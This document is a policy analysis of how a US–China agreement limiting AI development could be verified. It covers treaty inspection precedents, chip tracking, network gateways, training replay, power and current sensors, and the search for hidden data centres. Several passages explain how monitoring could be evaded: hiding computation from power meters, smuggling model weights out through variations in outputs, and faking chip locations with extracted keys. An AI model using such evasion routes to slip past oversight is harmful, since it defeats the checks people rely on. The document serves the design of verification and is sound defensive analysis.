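| INF Treaty (1987) | Declared missile sites and the gate of one factory in each country | 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 15 and then 10 | Confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles; some Soviet-made missiles in Eastern Europe were missing from the declarations |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Missiles, bombers and the number of warheads on a chosen missile | Up to 18 a year under New START | Confirmed many declared numbers; covers sometimes got in the way |
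| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Weapons sites, chemical plants and, on challenge, any other site | At most 20 a year per country for the lower-risk plants; no fixed limit on challenges | Confirmed the destruction of declared stocks; missed weapons that Syria kept |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Depends on the type of plant and the amount of material | Caught a false North Korean declaration; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
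| Biological weapons protocol (draft, 2001) | Declared laboratories, largely as the host chose | A limited number of short visits a year | Never took effect |

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of missile factories under the treaty as a precedent for AI. For 13 years, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle leaving the factory that was large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory itself. The system worked for declared missiles, but in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty and had not mentioned in the negotiations. The Russian missile that ended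 the treaty appeared after inspections had stopped in 2001, so the United States had to find it through intelligence.

The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads under a cover that hid their design. US officials complained that some Russian covers made it impossible to confirm the number of warheads. START I also required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the information needed to read it. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

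The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the strongest right to a challenge inspection. Any member can request one in any other member country, and the treaty's 41-member council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No government requested one in the first 25 years. A failed search would make the suspect look innocent, and a government that requests an inspection may face a similar request itself. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, had kept some weapons back. Investigators later held its forces responsible for sarin attacks in 2017.

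The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a bank's accounts. According to Scher and colleagues, it uses inspectors and more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. In 1992 its analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre during the 1980s while secret work went on in others nearby. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples to look for undeclared work.

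Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Giving inspectors more access would have made cheating easier to detect but exposed more of those secrets.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a conflict between transparency and security has prevented many arms control agreements. A deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but what inspectors learn may also help their government attack the host or build better weapons against it. If no level of access both deters cheating and keeps the host secure, the deal fails even when both governments would be better off with it.

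Their model gives the level of monitoring needed to deter cheating. In a slightly simplified form, a state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects it, S is what the cheating state loses if the deal collapses, G is the gain from a successful effort, and k is the effort's cost. The other state is assumed to learn of a successful effort at once.

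Inspectors do not have to catch every violation, as an example with invented numbers shows. If λ is 0.2, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1, the state keeps its promise as long as the chance of detection is at least 31%. If G rises to 80, the minimum rises to 69%. The host also has a maximum level of openness, above which the other side would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that maximum is 50%, a deal is possible when the minimum is 31% but not when it is 69%.

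Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several cases.

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. British naval leaders feared that inspectors would see how small their stocks of war material were, or what one called the "bareness of the cupboard".
- In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid weapons programmes, which also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed spies in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the Iraqi government. US officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons.
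- In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty. American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons factories. They settled for more limited visits and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

The Iraqi case is the most persuasive, because recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger from inspectors. The INF case is less clear, because better inspection methods were not the only change between the two rounds of negotiations. Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as that caused by a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try intensive verification.

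### What an AI inspection could reveal

The trade-off depends on what the inspectors need to see.

| What inspectors check | What they need to see | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a declared data centre | The computer halls and serial numbers | Targets: the layout, power supply and cooling |
| Whether a training run follows the rules | Training code, data and records | Methods that a rival could copy |
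| What a model can do | The model itself, or controlled access to it | The weights, if security fails, and flaws that an attacker could use |

Counting AI chips is similar to counting battleships. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are, so an inspector's visit would reveal little about their location. The inside is more sensitive, because details of the cooling or power system would help someone plan sabotage. Each government would want those details under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other by threatening to disable AI projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Finding hidden data centres would be harder.

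Training code is more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in limiting the military use of a technology without losing its civilian benefits. The code for a permitted medical model and for a banned one could look similar, so inspectors would have to study it closely. They could then easily remember a useful training method and take it home.

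An AI model's weights have no close equivalent in the missile treaties. An inspector who saw a Soviet missile could not leave with a working copy, but someone who copied a model's weights could run the model. A host country therefore has a stronger reason to keep foreign equipment away from its AI computers than away from its missile bases.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. A neutral body could carry out the inspections and report only whether the host had complied, but both governments would have to trust it not to leak. Better remote monitoring could reduce the need for visits. Open societies also have fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident. This would make American data centres somewhat easier to inspect than Chinese ones, though the leading American laboratories guard their methods closely too.

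### China's record with inspectors

China had accepted 710 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, published by China Daily, gives 701 by the end of 2024, an average of about 25 a year since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and says that 508 were at civilian industrial sites. China has more declared and inspected industrial facilities than any other member, according to OPCW (2023).

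Some of the other visits concern weapons that Japanese forces left in China during the Second World War. By September 2024, Japan and China had declared more than 127,000 of these items, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of more than 105,000, according to OPCW (2024). China has an interest in this work because Japan must remove a danger from Chinese soil.

In 2022 the OPCW's director-general said that travel restrictions in China would prevent the organisation from completing its industrial inspections that year. China rejected the blame as "inconsistent with the facts" and said it was working to resume the visits (China, 2022).

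China's nuclear commitments are narrower. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so it does not have to accept the inspections required of countries without nuclear weapons. China offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA inspects a few of them. Chinese military sites are not subject to IAEA inspection.

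China refuses to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, that those two countries should make deep cuts first, and that it would never use nuclear weapons first. In its white paper on arms control, China repeats the no-first-use pledge but says little about why it is building so many more weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thinks that greater openness about the arsenal was never likely. Chinese participants in unofficial nuclear talks had defended secrecy as protection for a small arsenal, a reason that weakens as the arsenal grows.

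The trade-off helps explain China's behaviour in the two fields, since inspectors could learn a lot that would help an attacker from a missile base but little from a dye factory. The 710 chemical inspections are therefore good evidence that Chinese officials and companies can host foreign inspectors, but weak evidence that the government would admit them to a secret AI project.

### The weapons laboratories' exchanges

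American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had unusual access to each other's work before 1999. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Harold Agnew, a former head of the laboratory, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse.

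Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, three of them connected with US intelligence work on foreign weapons. Information from such visits about the rock and the tunnels' depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. The United States did not offer equal access, and the Energy Department refused when Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994.

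The US government approved a formal exchange programme with China in July 1994. According to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), the participants acted unofficially, but officials from six US agencies supervised the American side. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Scientists from both countries compared ways to monitor a nuclear test ban and discussed export controls. In mid-1998, near Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

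In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint study of ground vibrations from mining, to help tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been, which is the reason Coe and Vaynman would expect. The fear was reasonable, since estimates of a test's yield depend on the local rock, as in the private seismic project of 1986, and the Americans had already used samples from Lop Nur to improve their estimates.

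#### The Cox Report

The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing secret information on the W88, an advanced submarine warhead, and six other US warheads. The exchanges stopped as American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact and the Chinese government cut its ties with the laboratories.

A US government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed the espionage that year and judged that it had probably sped up Chinese weapons development. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate study of the value of scientific contacts. Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the Cox Report gave no evidence that China had obtained documents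 with detailed weapon designs. China denied stealing anything, according to the Arms Control Association.

The evidence against the exchange programme itself was weak, because the CIA had learned of the W88 leak from a Chinese informant in 1995, before the workshops began. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source, though Hecker says no one has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, said that elaborate controls had been in place from the start, but Livermore, like Hecker, had a reputation to protect.

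Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of one sentence. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that the US Energy Department must state in writing that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials under President George W. Bush would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists by leading many people in China to believe that the scientists had copied their weapons.

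Civilian work continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, American and Chinese experts improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. But the Americans lost direct contact with the weapons laboratories and could not tell how far Chinese military sites had adopted the same methods.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would go much further than any of these treaties. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

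- Chips: governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. They would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.
- Training: the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the coalition's technical staff would see the code and data. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.
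- Use: inspectors, cameras and technical monitoring would check what the chips were doing. Sensitive sites could allow foreign inspectors less physical access.
- Research: American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.
- Suspected sites: a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an approved request. Each country would receive at most 20 of these inspections a year.

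The training limit is very strict, at one hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The low limit allows for better training methods, which each year reduce the number of operations needed to build an equally capable model.

A serious weakness of the challenge inspections is that the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. An executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and the two countries would be its first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it.

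Twenty visits a year would also be far too few for a random search. If a hidden cluster were in one of 1,000 possible buildings, inspectors would have a 2% chance of finding it in a year. Intelligence agencies would have to narrow the list to 25 buildings to raise the chance to 80%. The draft relies heavily on these agencies and on informants, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

Another objection is that China will not accept such openness while it thinks it is behind. Kimmel argues this about Plan A, a similar proposal that would have countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China may see such a deal as a hidden way to contain it, and it seems to be trying to catch up in nuclear weapons before it negotiates.

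The British fears of 1932 support this objection, since a weaker state may not want inspectors to see how weak it is. A halt would also leave the United States with more advanced chips, which it could use if the agreement collapsed. But a state that is behind would also gain, because the draft would stop the leader from moving further ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead, so American officials could be the first to refuse.

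China's record suggests it might more easily accept inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where every member has the same duties, an international organisation sends the inspectors, and most visits in China are to civilian plants. An AI agreement that began with chip counts at commercial data centres would be fairly similar. The draft would also bring American inspectors to military computing sites and let American officials question Chinese researchers, which is much closer to what China has refused in nuclear arms control.

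## Checking how data centres and chips are used

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre to estimate how much computing they could do, but the count doesn't show what they were used for. To check a limit on AI training, the inspector also has to find out which models the chips trained and whether other chips were in use elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, describes how a government could check both. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It leaves out smaller projects because checking them could mean intruding on small computing clusters and even home computers.

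### Four claims to check

A government that says it is keeping an agreement on large AI projects is making four claims:

1. It trained and ran its declared models in the way it described.
2. Those models, with their data and code, pass the agreed tests.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, and no scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rules.

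A party that wanted to cheat would break the agreement where inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, it would build the hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: features built into chips, taps on network cables, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could check all four claims, so using several would provide redundancy. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expect that cheats could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

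### Features built into chips

Many AI chips can already check their own software when they start up and encrypt data while they work on it. A more secure chip could also record which code and models it ran, and sign the record with a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors would compare the signed record with the operator's declaration. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

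Engineers have also proposed meters that count a chip's operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design in which thousands of small security blocks each hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a benchmark for computing power. The H100 already has counters, but they are for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's own software. No one has built a working prototype of a meter secure enough for a treaty.

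Both governments would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. A hidden flaw could let the owner falsify the record, or let a foreign government spy on the chip or disable it.

### Why neither country trusts the other's chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of either at the time.

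Members of Congress proposed tracking exported chips in the Chip Security Act, which they introduced in May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to make sure that exported advanced chips had a security mechanism to show whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be location signals from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. In November 2026, negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence law.

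The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

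Servers in known places can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. This can show that a chip is in Europe rather than China, but telling Hong Kong from Shenzhen, across the border, would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies as the main weakness, because someone who extracted it could fake the location.

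*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location checks as a way to enforce American export controls. Inspectors under a US-China agreement would want much the same information, but they would use it to verify compliance with the agreement. Under export controls, a Chinese company that buys a chip with such a feature would be sending signals to a rival country's regulators and getting nothing in return. If the US government first imposes tracking unilaterally, it will find it harder to persuade China later that a similar device is neutral.

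The fear of remote shutdown also has some basis. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements, four of which included kill switches. Baker and colleagues recommend that any remote shutdown require the approval of several parties.

American inspectors would have no more reason to trust records signed by Chinese chips than Chinese inspectors have to trust records signed by Nvidia chips. Some of China's largest data centres run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the US government has restricted Huawei for years, partly over fears of spying.

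### Network taps and the June 2026 gateway

Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem, because both governments can examine them before installing them in an existing data centre. One such device is a tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. Taps between chips could show whether the chips' traffic matched the declared work, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

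Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps only on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. They wanted to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust, because a survey of chip-checking methods had found no single technique that could rule out tampering by a capable state.

1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway.
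2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that the operator could use to carry hidden signals, and sends messages on a fixed schedule. Where this requires random numbers, both sides help to generate them, so neither controls the result.
3. It computes a digital fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspector.
4. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can then confirm that no secrets are leaving.
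5. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with a probability of 96%:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The number of checks does not depend on how much data the centre handles, which makes the method affordable for very large sites.

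No one has built the gateway. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The designers point out the main components already exist, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but the inspector has to be sure that the gateway is the data centre's only connection to the outside. The gateway limits what leaves the building but not what the chips do inside it. Its largest weakness is that a re-run cannot fully reproduce small variations in an AI model's answers, and these variations can hide information. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips all answering users at full capacity, about 40 megabits of hidden information could get through per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model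 out of the building in less than three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would largely close this gap, and some developers have already published software that makes this possible.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler use of network equipment that needs no access to code. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to watch the cables.

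### Replaying a piece of training

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as electric power. Baker and colleagues combine them with a re-run of part of the declared work, which shows whether the operator did that work.

1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals and immediately gives the inspector a fingerprint of each.
2. The developer later supplies the snapshots, training code and data to a secure computer cluster that both sides have examined.
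3. The inspector picks a stretch of training at random.
4. The cluster loads the snapshot from the start of that stretch, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. The inspector learns whether they match but does not see the model or the code.

Suppose a developer used 100,000 chips for 90 days and divided the run into 10,000 stretches of about 13 minutes each. If 1% of the stretches were false, replaying 300 of them would catch at least one with a probability of 95%:

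1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This would repeat 3% of the training and use about 3,000 chips for another 90 days. Shorter stretches would require less computing, but the developer would have to store more snapshots, each of which can take up terabytes.

Two runs of the same computation may still differ slightly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The test therefore needs a tolerance wide enough for an honest developer to pass and narrow enough to catch false data. Researchers also need better tests for detecting fake records designed to pass a replay. Trusted clusters raise a political problem, because each government would have to let its most valuable code run on a machine that the other had helped to inspect.

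### A compute account

Replay confirms that the declared work took place, but the chips might also have done other work. Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing everything the chips did with what the operator declared.

Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. If they run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

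If inspectors can measure this total only to within 5%, they cannot account for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The table compares this gap with the number of operations used to train some known models and with legal limits.

| Model or limit | Operations | Size of the gap in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | About 50 times as large |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Almost five times as large |
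| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 40% as large |
| Training ban in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence | 10²⁴ | 16 times as large |
| EU threshold for models that pose systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.6 times as large |
| FRONTIER Act threshold (US bill) | 10²⁶ | 16% as large |

The model figures use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each piece of text in training. Leading American companies do not publish the figures needed to make the same calculation for their newest models.

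A 5% error would therefore be acceptable for a limit of 10²⁶ operations on one data centre, but too large for a limit of 10²⁴. A country could also hide more computation across several large data centres, each measured with a 5% error, than in any one of them.

### What a power meter can measure

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should give some idea of the total computing work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, to calculate how much work an operator could hide from such a meter. They found that an operator could hide a lot, because the energy a chip uses for one operation varies a great deal.

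| What inspectors know or assume, besides the power reading | Hidden work they could not rule out, as a share of the chip's peak capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The same, and that the hidden work uses a format suited to frontier training | 66% |
| The declared number format, the chip's operating speed, and the energy cost of the declared work from a re-run | 34% |
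| All of the line above, and that the hidden work resembles two AI workloads the researchers tested | 7.1% |
| All of the line above, and a narrower range for the chip's background power use | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because the chip can perform some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. It is a cautious upper limit that a real cheat might not reach. But in an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of peak capacity without changing the total energy used.

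In the 90-day example, the chips' peak capacity is about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same shares applied to the whole data centre, 41% of that capacity would be as much work as the entire declared run. The most favourable figure, 5.9%, would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the gap in the compute account. An inspector using only power readings could not reduce the error to 5% of the work done. Even the 34% figure depends on knowing the chip's speed, which no inspector can yet measure securely.

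The researchers did not test a whole data centre, where shared cooling and power equipment would add uncertainty. Other measurements, such as the radio signals that chips give off, might reduce that uncertainty.

### Recognising declared work from supply current

A power meter's total shows roughly how much work a chip did, and rapid changes in the current can help show what kind of work it was. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson fitted a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program trained on recordings of permitted activity (answering users and sitting idle) flagged everything else.

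The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained banned training, including training that the researcher had disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal work, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier programs learned from examples of banned training instead. They were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but their detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not in those examples. Programs that learn only from permitted work don't require developers to guess how a cheat will disguise banned training.

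The result may not hold for a large data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore most false alarms by responding only when many chips raised alarms together, but no one has tested this. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would trigger one too.

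The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. With recordings from only one day, the program flagged 29% of normal work on other days. If the recordings were incomplete or the operator had tampered with them, the program could miss all the hidden training with no sign that it had failed. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and regularly run some known training to check that the program flags it.

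### Staff and intelligence

Three of the six layers rely on people and need little new technology.

| Layer | What it collects | How inspectors could check it | Whom each side must trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from engineers and other staff | Visit the site or examine its records | Staff must trust the programme to protect them, and governments must trust that a rival did not plant the report | A safe way to report to a foreign or joint body |
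| Interviews | Answers about projects, sites and working practices | Compare the answers of different people and look for contradictions | The host must trust interviewers not to seek trade secrets | Agreed limits on questions, and protection for those who answer |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and access to computer networks | Compare with declarations and other sources | Neither side needs the other's cooperation, but other countries must trust the agency's account | A way to share evidence without exposing its source |

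The chance that someone will report a violation depends on how many people know about it. In a hypothetical case where each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if only 20 do. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose the most loyal people for a secret project. In both countries, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret military project could go to prison.

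Intelligence agencies are already at work, but a host that finds a foreign agency in a data centre's network may suspect sabotage.

### Finding hidden data centres

None of the devices described so far can find a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think finding these hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as violations require less computing.

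#### Chip production records

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to declared data centres. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Another is that better methods of distributed training may let many small data centres work as one.

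Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to about a million, which would still be enough for ten data centres like the one in the compute account.

Production records also help outsiders estimate what China can make for itself. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output depends largely on its supply of fast memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in usable memory equal to ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

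#### Power and satellite images

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

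Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres as the data centres get smaller. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of other businesses that use as much power.

These figures apply to sites that no one has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders could not confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification? (2026)* considers the seabed as another hiding place, but says it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models.

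Satellites would be almost no help in enforcing the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement on superintelligence.

#### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Huawei has an unusually large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing power from commercial satellite images and public documents.

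1. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs. Four buildings had enough for a total of 286 megawatts of computing equipment, while buildings in another part of the site had too little to house many AI chips.
2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and moving fans. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed a four-month delay before installation, to work out which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
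4. They converted these to the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

At 40% of capacity, the Horinger chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (range roughly 1.1 to 4.4 × 10²⁶). Even the low figure is above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. American analysts can therefore be fairly confident that the site could train a model of that size, but not that it has done so. Inspectors could use the estimate to spot a grossly false declaration, such as one that listed 10,000 chips, but not to tell an honest count from one that was 30% too low.

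### What inspectors could use now

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Available without the host's permission | Satellite images, chip sales records, intelligence |
| Available with the host's permission | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, cloud companies' billing records, ordinary power meters |
| Needs further development and trials | Network gateways, supply-current sensors, trusted clusters for replay |
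| Likely to take about five to eight years | Secure meters inside most AI chips |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari also found that, of 20 hardware measures, the ones a treaty needs most were generally the least developed. Delay matters because tracking will become harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips. Add-on devices could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

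Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors who live beside a data centre, watch its cables and question its staff can learn a lot with simple equipment, but they also learn more of the host's secrets. Today's tools would be enough to support an agreement in which the United States and China declare large commercial data centres and let visitors count the chips. With these tools, a strict limit on training would be workable only if both governments accepted much more intrusive inspections than China has allowed at its military sites.

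### How more efficient training weakens a threshold

As training methods improve, a fixed threshold allows stronger models each year.

Suppose the number of operations needed for a given model falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years:

10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

The gap of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the compute account is too small to train this model today, but would be large enough after about 20 months. Hidden sites would become a problem sooner. Training the model in 90 days now takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% of capacity. After 13 months it would take fewer than 10,000, about the number at which satellite detection begins to fail, and after three years only about 1,200. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

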